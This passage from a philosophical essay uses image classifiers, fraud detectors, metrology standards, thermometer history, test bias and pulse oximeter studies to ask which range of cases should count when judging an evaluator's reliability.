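Athena has years of experience with barns, but in a district with many barn façades, her usual skill leads her to mistake many of them for barns. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now believes that any yellow building is a barn, which happens to be right every time in this district. Henderson and Horgan nevertheless judge that Athena is justified and Fortuna isn't. We can grant that Athena is justified and still deny that Henry, in the original barn case, has knowledge, because knowledge requires more than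 justification.

Their wide range gives the verdicts they want. Athena's skill would work in most of the worlds they count, but calling yellow buildings barns would not. Counting only nearby buildings would reverse both verdicts, so anyone who wants a narrower range has to address these two cases.

### An argument from image classifiers

Buijsman nevertheless defends a narrower range. He imagines a person who can't see an image but learns from a classifier that it contains a dog. She has heard that the system did well in tests but knows little else about it. She simply believes the output, as she might believe a stranger who told her the time.

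According to reliabilism, a person who believes a classifier's output is justified only if believing the classifier is a reliable process. The developer can point to an accuracy above 90% on a set of test images, but that set is small compared with everything the classifier could receive. Any grid of pixel values is a possible input, and many of these grids look like television static. A classifier that has to name an object will be wrong about nearly all of those. Adversarial attacks cause further errors. Buijsman cites a yellow bus labelled as an ostrich and a picture of three dogs labelled as a train and a person.

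A model can still be unreliable when only realistic pictures count. Buijsman reports that Alcorn and colleagues (2019) showed a model images of vehicles in many positions. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter with full confidence in their usual poses. But when the scooter was tilted into a wheelie, the model labelled it a parachute, and it labelled an overturned fire truck a bobsled. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses. Models can also misclassify ordinary, unstaged photographs, as when one labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel a banana.

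Distribution shifts cause errors too. Before the pandemic, some fraud detectors treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. Such purchases stopped being a useful sign of fraud when many people began making them.

Forming beliefs from a classifier's outputs is unreliable, whether we count all possible inputs or only realistic ones. Yet Buijsman thinks people can form justified beliefs this way. The vision models that make mistakes on realistic inputs also guide cars fairly well on motorways, and a simple model can predict house prices better than people do for the kinds of house in its training data. If some of these beliefs are justified, and justification requires reliability, we must be judging reliability over a smaller set of inputs. He sees no reason to treat AI systems differently from other sources of belief, so he concludes that the set should be smaller for every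 belief-forming process.

The vehicle results come from models that are several years old, and newer ones may handle an overturned bus better. But the argument depends only on there being some large range of possible inputs on which the model fails. Human eyesight also fails over a huge range of possible scenes, from moonless nights to halls of mirrors, and few of us would conclude that it never justifies a belief. The same reasoning counts against denying that the person at the computer is justified in believing anything.

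The 97% is more open to challenge as a measure of unreliability, because it gives an upside-down bus the same weight as one standing on its wheels. Suppose a model is right about 3% of poses and wrong about the rest, but 99% of the vehicles it is shown are in that 3%. It is then right 99% of the time in use. Someone who counts actual uses, as Goldman did, or typical situations, as Alston did, can call it reliable without shrinking the range any further. The vehicle poses therefore refute only the view that all possible inputs count.

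Systems that classify faces by gender give Buijsman a better case against Goldman and Alston. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that such systems were right about 99% of the time for white men but 65.3% of the time for the worst-served group, not very far above the 50% expected from guessing. All of these faces are normal, and people used the systems on all of them. Considering only "actual uses" or "typical situations" therefore doesn't separate the faces a system handles well from those it handles badly.

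If a system is used only on these two groups, and 90% of the photographs come from the well-served group, its overall accuracy is 95.6%. A reliabilist who counts every use would probably say that its verdicts justify belief, including those about people for whom it is wrong a third of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the accuracy falls to 68.7%, and by the same count none of its verdicts justify belief, even about the group for which it is almost always right. In both cases, whether a belief about one person is justified depends on how many photographs of other people the system happens to process. That seems wrong, and it is the best reason in Buijsman's paper for preferring a local count.

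### Narrower processes

A defender of the global view can try to get the same result by describing the process more narrowly, perhaps as "believing this classifier about upright vehicles". That process would be reliable even if we counted every use of it. Buijsman accepts that one can describe the process this way, but he objects that nearly all the rules philosophers have proposed for the generality problem select a broader description.

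Comesaña's rule identifies the process by the belief and the evidence for it. The user's evidence is the system's report that there is a bus, which is the same whichever way up the bus is. Martin Jönsson's rule relies on how ordinary people describe the way beliefs are formed. When he showed people video clips and asked how the characters had reached their conclusions, they largely agreed on verbs such as "seeing" and "hearing" and seldom mentioned special conditions. They would presumably say that our user believes there is a bus because the computer reported one.

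Jack Lyons's rule groups together beliefs that come from the same mental steps, with the same values for any psychological variable that affects those steps, such as how the person divides her attention. The angle of a bus in a picture she can't see doesn't affect her thinking, so it doesn't change the grouping. On this view, a birdwatcher who identifies every species by one procedure is equally justified about all of them, even if, unknown to her, the procedure works much better for gulls than for warblers. Lyons and Buijsman therefore disagree about what justification depends on, not just about how to label processes. Lyons considers how good a person's way of thinking is overall, while Buijsman considers how good it is for beliefs like the one in question.

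James Beebe's rule selects narrow processes, which seems to be what the global view needs. It starts with all beliefs formed by solving the same kind of problem with the same procedure in the same kind of mind. It then divides them by any factor that changes the probability of a true belief, and stops when no such factor remains. For recognising trees, lighting and distance would count as factors, but the day of the week wouldn't. For a classifier, whether the input resembled the training data would count.

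Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that the rule goes too far. Suppose it selects type T for a belief that happens to be true, and suppose T is less than perfectly reliable. Let T⁺ be the set of all the uses of T that produced true beliefs. Then

P(true | T⁺) = 1, while P(true | T) < 1.

Belonging to T⁺ changes the probability of truth, so the rule requires us to divide T again, which contradicts our assumption that the dividing was over. The selected type must therefore be perfectly reliable whenever the belief is true. The same argument, applied to the uses that produced false beliefs, shows that its reliability is zero whenever the belief is false. Every lucky guess would then be justified and every honest mistake unjustified, which removes the difference between justification and truth.

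Ignoring small changes in probability does not prevent this. Suppose we divide a type only when a factor shifts its reliability by at least some threshold below 50 percentage points. A type that is 80% reliable is only 20 points from its true cases, but it is 80 points from its false ones, so we still have to divide it. Any type's reliability is at least 50 points from either 0% or 100%.

One could also forbid factors that refer to whether the belief is true, which is how Wesley Salmon avoided a similar collapse when assigning probabilities to single events. To show that this is not enough, Dutant and Olsson imagine a version of Smith who calls any tree with fairly big leaves a maple. His method is bad and his beliefs are unjustified, but he is usually right near maples. The factor "near maples" doesn't refer to whether his belief is true, so the amended rule would select "judging by big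 leaves near maples" and he would count as reliable. Kampa, in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*, has since proposed a variant of Beebe's rule designed to meet their objections.

Narrowing the range of cases has the same risk as narrowing the process. If we may drop cases until the evaluator looks good, we can end up with only the case at hand, and the evaluator then counts as reliable whenever its belief in that case is true. Buijsman accepts that we must fix the range without first checking where the evaluator succeeds.

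### A range of similar cases

If we use Graham's normal circumstances as such a range, we can't define them for an AI system as the cases that resemble its training data. The system does get its function from training, but the people who assemble the data can easily leave out normal cases. Buijsman mentions a system that read a stop sign with a few strips of tape on it as a speed-limit sign. Its training data included no such sign, but a stop sign with tape on it is a normal thing to find at a junction, so we would blame the data for the mistake.

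The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because designers may hope for far more or far less than the system can do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 handled more tasks than its makers had probably intended, and its users seem justified in relying on it for the unexpected ones too.

Buijsman himself proposes restricting the range of cases in two ways, by what the belief is about and by the input that led to it. When a classifier reports a hammer, we should count other cases in which it reports a hammer and cases in which there is a hammer but it reports something else, so that misses count against it as well as false alarms. How well it recognises printers is irrelevant. Accuracy can differ greatly between objects, and Buijsman reports that vision models tend to be good at recognising teapots, cats and hammers but bad at recognising screens and printers.

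Among those cases, we should count only the ones whose inputs are similar to the actual input. Computer scientists have several measures of similarity. One that Buijsman gives as an example compares two cases x and x′ by adding up the differences between them:

distance = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here k runs over the variables that describe a case, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of the k-th variable, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by MADₖ stops variables with large numbers from dominating the distance. If the MAD among loan applicants is ten years for age and £12,000 for income, two applicants who differ by five years and £6,000 are at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

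The range also excludes implausible changes, such as a third eye on a face. The range for a photograph of a white man consists mainly of other white men's faces, on which the gender classifier is reliable, but the same system often fails on the faces in the range for a photograph of a Black woman.

Buijsman needs a measure that tracks the features we care about, and a formula can't determine which features those are. Vandenburgh objects to pixel distance because a patient who moves slightly may change much of her X-ray, and the same objection applies here. Two photographs of one face in different light could be further apart, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two people in the same light.

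The proposal resembles safety but is more lenient, because it allows some errors among the similar cases and probably covers a wider set of them. Buijsman adds that the success must not be accidental. A classifier trained on many white men's faces is accurate on such faces because of that training, whereas Fortuna is right about yellow buildings by luck. He leaves a full account of the difference between accident and design to later work. This is a considerable gap, since his treatment of Fortuna may depend on it.

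### Adding instead of multiplying, and a country of façades

Lyons gives an example that is a problem for measuring reliability over only a narrow range of cases. Someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. This gives the right answer for 2 × 2, but surely he isn't justified in believing that answer. If the range contained only this problem, his method would be perfectly reliable.

With positive whole numbers, his method of adding instead of multiplying gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, because mn = m + n can be rewritten as (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1. Even if we let each number vary by only one, he gets just one of the nine problems right. The method is still unreliable if we consider only problems where he answers "4" or where 4 is the correct answer. He answers "4" for 1 × 3, 2 × 2 and 3 × 1, and 4 is correct for 1 × 4, 2 × 2 and 4 × 1, so he gets one of five different problems right.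 Buijsman's proposal handles the case well as long as the range has some minimum size.

Fortuna is also less of a problem than she first appears. Repainting a barn is a small change to what she sees, so the range of cases includes red barns, which she would fail to recognise, and presumably yellow houses outside the district. She therefore counts as unreliable whether or not her success was an accident.

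Athena's case is harder. Buijsman's range includes similar buildings wherever they are. If the district of façades is small, most of the buildings that look like barns to her are real barns elsewhere, so she remains justified. But if the district is large and varied enough to fill the range, he concludes that she is unjustified there, though she may not be to blame, since continuing to trust her experience could be the only rational thing for her to do.

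Suppose 100,000 buildings look like barns from the road, and Athena takes them all for barns. If 1,000 are façades, all in one district, she is right about 99% of the buildings. If the number of façades then rises to 60,000 of the 100,000, she is right about only 40%. Somewhere in between, she would lose her justification for believing that the building in front of her is a barn, although neither she nor the building has changed. Defenders of Henderson and Horgan will find this hard to accept. It is less strange if we think of Athena as an instrument, because a barn detector that was right 40% of the time would be useless, however good it had been before.

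The figures also show that Buijsman leaves open which population the cases should come from. A barn and a façade can look identical, so similarity of input narrows the choice of cases but doesn't determine how many of each to count. That depends on how common each is in the population we choose, which could be the district, the country or the world.

Buijsman's view also has the awkward consequence that two users with the same evidence can differ in whether their beliefs are justified. Suppose each reads the word "woman" on a screen and can't see the photograph. The system is right 99% of the time for the group in the first user's photograph, but only 65.3% of the time for the group in the second's. On Buijsman's account, the first user is justified and the second isn't, though neither could find out which she is. Reliabilists are used to this, because they hold that justification depends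 partly on facts outside the believer's mind. But a user who has to act on the word "woman" still has only the system's average accuracy to go by, unless she can recognise the range of cases in which it fails.

### Which period counts

An evaluator can also be reliable in one year and unreliable in the next. Frise points out that reliabilists rarely say which period counts, even when they say which possible worlds count. Solving the generality problem wouldn't settle this. Even if we agreed that the relevant process was vision in good light, we would still have to decide whether to count its past uses, its future uses or those close to the present.

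He sets out five definitions. Enduring Reliability requires a process's total record to be good enough at every moment from its first use onward. Opportune Reliability requires that record to be good enough at one special moment, perhaps the time of the last use. Period Reliability counts only the uses within a fixed stretch of time. Under these three definitions, a process is either always reliable or never reliable, while the other two allow its reliability to change. Historical Reliability counts every use so far, and Proximate Reliability counts uses shortly before or after the time in question.

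Suppose a bank uses a fraud detector that gives the same number of verdicts each month. It is right 95% of the time for the first 24 months. Then customers' habits change, and it is right 40% of the time for another 12 months, after which the bank retires it. In this example, "good enough" means right at least 80% of the time, and "near" means within three months before or after.

| | End of month 12 | End of month 23 | End of month 30 |
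|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in that month | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| Historical Reliability | Reliable (95%) | Reliable (95%) | Reliable (84%) |
| Proximate Reliability | Reliable (95%) | Unreliable (77%) | Unreliable (40%) |
| Enduring Reliability | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |

On the historical definition, the detector remains reliable for nine months after it starts getting most cases wrong, because two good years keep its average up. On the proximate definition, it becomes unreliable while it is still working well, because the bad months ahead already count. On the enduring definition, it was never reliable, even in its first month, because its total accuracy eventually falls to 77%. If the bank had retired it after 30 months, the total would never have dropped below 84%, and the same definition would make it reliable throughout. Whether an analyst's belief in the first month was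 justified would then depend on a decision the bank made years later.

Frise has three general objections that he thinks defeat these definitions and any others. One is that the definitions would let us learn about history and the future just by thinking. Suppose we are sure that perception gives us justified beliefs, and that it can do so only if its record over all time is good. We could then infer that most people will never live inside machines that feed them false experiences, because if they did, the record would be bad. But nobody can know this just by thinking about justification. Judging perception by its record over a shorter period would limit the inference to recent times, but Frise considers any particular short period arbitrary.

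He also objects that a single belief can make too much difference. If a process has produced 799 true beliefs out of 1,000 and the standard is 80%, one more truth would have justified all 1,000, including the 200 that would still be false. Beliefs can also repeatedly gain and lose justification if the process's record keeps rising above and falling below the standard. As Maria watches a sunset, her belief that the sun is still setting could be justified, then unjustified, then justified again because of other people's mistakes that she has never heard of. Frise thinks that making the standard vague, as Goldman suggested, doesn't help, because a few remote errors could still decide whether her belief was clearly justified or borderline.

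The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few reliabilists besides Tolly (2019) have taken up the problem. It also raises the possibility that ordinary people may agree about which period matters, as they seem to agree about how to describe processes. A reliabilist can also reply that some reasonable choices of period remain if we drop Frise's more controversial premises, and that the rest of his case repeats older disputes about reliabilism.

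The armchair objection is weaker for instruments than for perception. It starts from our confidence that perception justifies belief, which we seem to have without checking its record. Nobody has that kind of confidence in a fraud detector. We think its verdicts justify belief because someone tested it, so any conclusion we draw about its record rests on evidence about that record. The objections about single errors and switching apply to any sharp standard, including the pass mark of a driving test, where we usually tolerate them.

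What the user learns can also matter more than the period. The encyclopedia describes Alice, who sees a red vase in good light and believes it is red. A friend then tells her, falsely, that it is a white vase under red lamps. Her eyesight is as reliable as before, but she no longer seems justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that no other reliable process available to the believer would have led her to give up the belief. Critics have found counterexamples to that condition, and Beddor surveys more recent theories that combine reliability with the believer's evidence. These theories suit the fraud detector well. An analyst who reads in month 25 that half the country has taken up gardening has a reason to doubt the next alert about a wheelbarrow, even though the detector's total accuracy is still above 90%.

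## How measurement practice handles conditions that spoil a reading

Philosophers have not agreed on which cases should count when we judge an evaluator's reliability, but makers of measuring instruments choose the cases and print them in the specification. The maker of a kitchen thermometer might promise that it is accurate to within one degree from 0 to 100°C, in a room between 5 and 40°C. A wrong reading in frying oil at 180°C would not break that promise.

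### Stated conditions

The standard terms of metrology, the science of measurement, come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology last issued it, with corrections, as JCGM (2012). A draft of the next edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote in April 2026 and keeps the terms explained here.

JCGM defines an influence quantity as one that does not affect the quantity actually being measured but does affect the relation between what the instrument shows and the measurement result. One example is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod. Steel grows by about 0.012% when it warms by 10°C, so a steel micrometer at 30°C would read a 100 mm rod at 20°C about 0.01 mm too short. The rod's own temperature isn't an influence quantity, because warming the rod changes its actual length.

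The vocabulary distinguishes three sets of operating conditions. Reference conditions are the ones prescribed for evaluating an instrument's performance or comparing results. Rated conditions must hold during a measurement for the instrument to perform as designed. Limiting conditions are extremes that the instrument must withstand without damage and still be accurate once it is back in its rated conditions. A shop scale, for example, might have reference conditions of 18 to 22°C, rated conditions of −10 to 40°C and limiting conditions of −25 to 60°C. A butcher can rely on it in a cold room at 0°C. In a freezer at −20°C he can't trust the reading, but the scale will work properly again when he brings it back to the cold room.

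An instrument's accuracy under reference conditions may be the best it ever achieves, so a buyer also needs to know how it performs across its rated conditions. For scales used in trade, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) sets maximum permissible errors. OIML's *rated operating conditions* (2022) defines these conditions as the range of influence quantities, such as temperature, over which the instrument is meant to stay within those errors. Suppose a shop scale's rated range includes 38°C. If the scale is accurate to a gram up to 35°C but 50 grams out at 38°C, it fails, even if its average error is small because the shop is hardly ever that hot. The maker can either improve the scale or lower its upper limit to 35°C. On this approach, an evaluator must be reliable in every condition within a stated range, and its maker decides how wide a range to claim.

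Engineers also plan for some conditions outside the range. A vocabulary entry hosted by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, defines a disturbance as an influence quantity that lies outside the rated conditions but within limits set by the relevant OIML recommendation. OIML's recommendation for electronic scales allows a scale to cope with a disturbance, such as an electrical surge, either by avoiding any significant fault or by detecting the fault and reacting to it, for instance by blanking the display. With the second option, the scale can still fail under some conditions, but the user can tell when it has.

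A stated range is useful only if the user can tell whether the present case falls inside it. Electropedia's *influence quantity* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, says that assigning a result requires knowing whether the relevant influence quantities lie within the specified range. Laboratories find this out by measuring the conditions separately. The guide from Eurachem (2026), a network of analytical chemistry organisations, tells them to monitor critical conditions and keep them within set limits. A wall thermometer can show a chemist that her balance is too warm, even if the balance gives no sign of it.

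By these standards, the fuel gauge that sticks at a quarter would have met its specification if Nissan had rated it only from a quarter to full. Few people would have bought a car with such a gauge, but those who did would have known not to rely on it once it reached a quarter.

### What a calibration covers

JCGM defines calibration as a two-step operation carried out "under specified conditions". A technician first compares the instrument's indications with known values from measurement standards, then uses the comparison to work out a result from any later indication. If a thermometer shows 0.2, 20.3 and 40.4°C in baths at 0, 20 and 40°C, she can subtract 0.3 from a reading of 20.3 and interpolate the correction for readings between those three. She can also correct for a known systematic error (one that stays constant or varies predictably) or widen the stated uncertainty to allow for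 it.

The three baths give her no direct evidence about 60°C. The straight line through her points may continue that far, but the fuel gauge shows that this assumption can fail badly. Someone who calibrated the gauge at full, three quarters, half and a quarter would find four perfect readings on a straight line, yet extending that line to an empty tank would give the wrong answer.

A calibration may also not work for a different kind of sample. A laboratory that calibrates a vitamin C test with vitamin C dissolved in water may get wrong results for milk if something else in milk interferes. Eurachem therefore recommends reference materials that behave like the samples the laboratory tests, a property called commutability. It also warns that correct use and periodic calibration do not necessarily ensure that an instrument performs adequately. Laboratories should check performance more often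 than the instrument has been found to drift out of acceptable limits.

Laboratories sometimes have good reason to use an instrument outside its calibrated range. EURAMET's *Extrapolation of SPRT calibrations below the triple point of argon* (2017), a guide from the association of European metrology institutes, covers platinum thermometers, which measure temperature through the electrical resistance of a wire. Technicians often calibrate the long-stem design down to 83.8 K, the triple point of argon, at which its solid, liquid and gas can exist together. Many laboratories use these thermometers in baths of liquid nitrogen at about 77.3 K, which is 6.5 K below that calibrated range.

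To find out whether this was safe, national institutes in five countries used a different design, the capsule thermometer, which they can calibrate at much lower temperatures. They calculated what a capsule would read if its calibration had stopped at argon, then compared that with its reading under the full calibration. For 17 capsules at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the largest difference was 0.26 thousandths of a degree at 77.3 K and 2.4 thousandths at 54.4 K. If the error at 77.3 K is equally likely to lie anywhere within ±0.26 thousandths, its standard deviation is 0.26/√3, or 0.15 thousandths, and EURAMET recommends adding this much uncertainty to the result.

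The allowance of ±0.26 thousandths may be slightly too small, because the Italian institute's differences reached 0.43 thousandths. EURAMET still considers the two sets of results consistent and attributes much of the British scatter to the experiments. It also concedes that there is "no absolute proof" that every thermometer of this type would behave the same way. The recommendation stops at 77.3 K and applies only to thermometers that meet the international temperature scale's requirements. Other platinum thermometers need their own checks, and laboratories should have at least two standard thermometers to compare.

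### Thermometers without a standard

The institutes could check their extrapolation because they had thermometers already calibrated at lower temperatures. Early nineteenth-century scientists had no such standard. Hasok Chang tells their story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Lecture notes from NYU reproduce his comparison of thermometers filled with three liquids:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
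|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each row gives the three readings at one temperature. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each tube and divided the space between them evenly. This method is correct only if the liquid expands evenly as it warms. Water doesn't, since it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C. Choosing between mercury and alcohol was harder, because to find out which expands evenly, one would have to plot its volume against temperature, and that requires a thermometer one already trusts. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement.

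Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) explains that in the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers by comparing ones of the same kind that differed in details of their construction. At high temperatures, two mercury thermometers could disagree by more than 5°C if they were made with different glass. When he varied the density of the air in air thermometers, their readings differed by at most about 0.3°C.

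Regnault's method assumes only that a body has one temperature at a time. If two mercury thermometers in the same bath give different readings, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true temperature. Comparing thermometers therefore reveals a range where they are unreliable, the high temperatures at which the glass affects the reading. Nobody could have found this range by studying a single thermometer.

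Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence, because they can share an error. Two fuel gauges stuck at the same reading would agree even if the tank were empty. Varying the density of the air could not reveal an error that all air thermometers shared, and the NYU notes point out that Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature. His comparisons also reached only about 340°C, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. For hotter objects, scientists tried methods that relied on other assumptions. One method measured how much a platinum bar expanded, assuming that platinum expands evenly. Another measured how much ice a hot object melted, assuming that the object's capacity to hold heat stays constant. Agreement between these methods is better evidence than agreement between two air thermometers, because different methods are less likely to share an error.

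### Equal ability and equal scores

Psychologists who test mathematical ability have no independent standard either. They can still ask whether a test treats people of equal ability alike. A test has measurement invariance if the distribution of scores depends only on the true value and not on the group or condition:

P(X | T, G) = P(X | T)

Here X is the score, T is the true value of the thing measured, and G is the group or condition. Gideon Mellenbergh used this formula in 1989 to define an unbiased test item. It requires that two people with the same ability have the same chance of each score, whatever their group. Average scores can still differ between groups, because the groups may really differ in ability.

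A test can fail this requirement and still predict ability very well overall. Suppose 1,000 people, 900 native speakers and 100 who learned the language later, apply for an apprenticeship and take an arithmetic test made up of long word problems. In both groups, arithmetic ability follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. Random error also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5. Reading the problems lowers each second-language applicant's score by 10 points. Scores then have a correlation of 0.93 with ability, where 1 would be perfect. Without the 10-point reduction the correlation would be 0.95, so someone who looked only at the correlation would hardly notice the difference.

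If the pass mark is 50, a native speaker whose true ability is 55 fails only if random error lowers her score by more than 5 points, so she has an 84% chance of passing. A second-language speaker with the same ability scores 45 on average and passes only if random error raises her score by more than 5 points, so her chance is 16%. The correlation is high despite this gap because most applicants are native speakers, whom the test measures well.

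Test developers can't look up an applicant's true ability, so they look for bias in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The Mantel–Haenszel method uses the total test score as a stand-in for ability. At each total score k, the developer counts the native speakers who got the question right (Aₖ) and wrong (Bₖ), and the second-language speakers who got it right (Cₖ) and wrong (Dₖ). With Nₖ people at that score, the combined odds ratio is

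α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

A value of 1 means the question is equally hard for matched members of the two groups. Suppose 100 people from each group have a total score of 20, and 70 native speakers but only 50 second-language speakers get the question right. At a total score of 30, with 100 people from each group again, the figures are 90 and 80. Then α = (17.5 + 9)/(7.5 + 4), or about 2.3, so a native speaker's odds of getting the question right are more than twice those of a second-language speaker with the same total. A developer would normally test whether chance could explain the difference, then ask reviewers what about the question might have caused it.

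This method would miss the bias in the arithmetic test if every question were equally wordy. The penalty would lower the second-language applicants' totals too, so the method would match them with native speakers of lower ability, and every question would look fair. If half the questions were wordy and half were bare sums, the wordy ones would seem to favour native speakers and the sums second-language applicants. The statistics wouldn't show which half was biased, just as Regnault couldn't learn the true temperature from differences between his mercury thermometers' readings. Finding the biased half would take other evidence, perhaps from giving the applicants the same problems in their first language.

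Even on an invariant test, the same score can imply different abilities in different groups. Suppose we remove the language penalty, but the second-language applicants' average ability is 30 instead of 50. Random error now affects everyone alike. Someone who scores 50 has an expected ability of 50 if she is in the first group but 48 if she is in the second, because a score far above a group's average is more likely to include good luck. The distribution of scores given ability, P(X | T), is the same in both groups, but the distribution of ability given score, P(T | X), is not. A study of what readings imply about patients therefore can't show on its own whether an instrument works the same way for equal patients in different groups.

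### Valid tests and valid uses

Suppose the arithmetic test keeps its word problems. It then measures native speakers' ability well but understates everyone else's, and psychologists disagree about whether to call such a test valid. Samuel Messick, in *Validity* (1989), treated validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions based on test scores. On this view, whether the arithmetic test is valid depends on who is taking it and what will happen to those who fail.

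Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The people who want to use a test should write down each claim that leads from an applicant's answers to the decision, then look for the weakest one. For the apprenticeship, they might claim that the markers scored the answers correctly, that a different set of questions would have given a similar score, that the score reflects the arithmetic an apprentice does at work, and that people below 50 can't do the job. The first two claims might hold for the second-language applicants, but the third is false for them. Kane's approach would support using the test for native speakers but rule it out for the rest.

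Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this made validity far too complicated. They held that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. Validity is then a property of the test. Whether an employer should use the test is a separate question, which may involve ethics and the consequences of mistakes. The arithmetic test is biased, but it can be valid in this sense for both groups, because greater ability still raises a second-language applicant's score.

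Keeping these questions apart has some merit, since a thermometer still measures temperature when a doctor uses it to make a bad decision. And a strong correlation with ability would not satisfy Borsboom and colleagues if ability had no effect on the scores. But even under their definition, we still need to state a range. Fuel moves the sticking gauge's needle only when the tank is more than a quarter full, so whether the gauge is a valid measure of fuel depends on which fuel levels we mean. Kane's approach is more helpful for someone deciding whether to act on a reading, since a test can be valid by the causal definition and still be off by 10 points.

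### Patients unlike those in the trial

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* that a diagnostic test's hit rate and false-alarm rate can change with the mix of patients. A blood test that looks excellent when researchers try it on people with advanced cancer and on healthy volunteers may do much worse on people with early cancer or a different disease of the same organ. Doctors call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias when it makes a study's results misleading. Medical students often learn instead that a test's rates are fixed, and that only the meaning of a positive or negative result changes with how common the disease is.

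Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect in 366 adults tested with a dipstick that detects urinary infections. Before seeing the results, clinicians judged from each patient's signs and symptoms how likely an infection was. A laboratory culture of the urine later showed who was infected.

| Clinician's estimate before the test | Patients | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
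|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 107 | 92% | 58% |
| 50% or below | 259 | 56% | 22% |

The dipstick found nearly all the infections in patients who already seemed to have one, but little more than half in the other patients. One plausible explanation is that patients with obvious symptoms tend to have heavier infections, which leave more for the dipstick to detect.

These differences affect what a doctor should conclude from a negative result. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 20% chance of infection. With the rates for patients like him, a negative dipstick lowers the chance to about 12%. If she mistakenly used the rates from the more obvious cases, she would calculate 4.5%, and might send him home without ordering a culture. She can recognise this failing range, unlike many others, because she examines the patient before she sees the result. She can then order a culture whenever the symptoms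 are doubtful.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and compares how much of each the pulsing blood absorbs. To calibrate the device, the maker relates this comparison to saturation using blood samples and light signals recorded while healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen. For safety, researchers do not normally lower volunteers' saturation below about 70%, so readings below that depend on extrapolation.

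The calibration also depends on who volunteers. In *Effects of Skin Pigmentation on Pulse Oximeter Accuracy at Low Saturation*, Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005) tested three oximeters on volunteers with dark and light skin while lowering their oxygen in controlled steps. At low saturations the devices overestimated oxygen more in people with dark skin, and the error tended to grow as saturation fell. An oximeter could therefore be accurate for everyone at 98% but read too high for some people at the low levels where doctors need it most.

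Fifteen years later, *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings from hospital patients with more accurate arterial blood tests done within ten minutes of each reading. One set of readings came from patients at the University of Michigan in 2020, and the other from intensive care units in 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For readings of 92% to 96%, which usually reassure doctors, the researchers counted how often the blood test showed a saturation below 88%.

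| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| 178 hospitals | 17.0% | 6.2% |

In one study, a reassuring pulse oximeter reading was about three times as likely to hide low oxygen in a Black patient as in a white one. A second study, *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility* (2022), by Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, looked at Covid-19 patients who had both oximeter readings and arterial blood tests. It found hidden low oxygen in 28.5% of Black, 29.8% of non-Black Hispanic, 30.2% of Asian and 17.2% of white patients. During the pandemic, doctors used oxygen readings to decide who qualified for certain drugs, so an overestimate could delay treatment.

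The hospital figures describe patients' true saturation at a given reading. As the arithmetic test showed, such figures can differ between groups even if the instrument is invariant. If more of the Black patients were severely ill, more of them would have had low oxygen at any given reading. The hospital studies also used recorded race, which is a poor measure of skin colour, and included only patients whose doctors had ordered blood tests. Bickler and colleagues avoided the problem of differing severity by setting the oxygen level themselves and comparing readings at similar true values. Their study was small and used healthy people, but together with the hospital data it makes it unlikely that severity explains the whole gap.

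American rules made it easy to miss the problem. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2013 recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. The main measure of accuracy was the root-mean-square error:

A = √(average of (reading − blood value)²)

For ordinary finger clips, the root-mean-square error, A, should be no more than 3 percentage points over saturations from 70% to 100%. Suppose this error is 2 points for eight volunteers with light skin and 5.3 points for two with dark skin, with the same number of readings from each person. The pooled error is √(0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5.3²), or 2.97 points, so the oximeter passes.

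In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that proposed testing oximeters on at least 150 people, with a larger share of participants with dark skin, and comparing accuracy across skin tones, so good overall accuracy would no longer be enough. FDA guidance documents are recommendations and do not bind manufacturers, and a new testing standard does not by itself correct the oximeters already in hospitals. A nurse who knows about the error can order a blood test when a patient looks more ill than the reading suggests. Subtracting a fixed number for every patient with dark skin would be less safe, because the error varies between devices and between people with similar skin.

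### Rules about stating conditions

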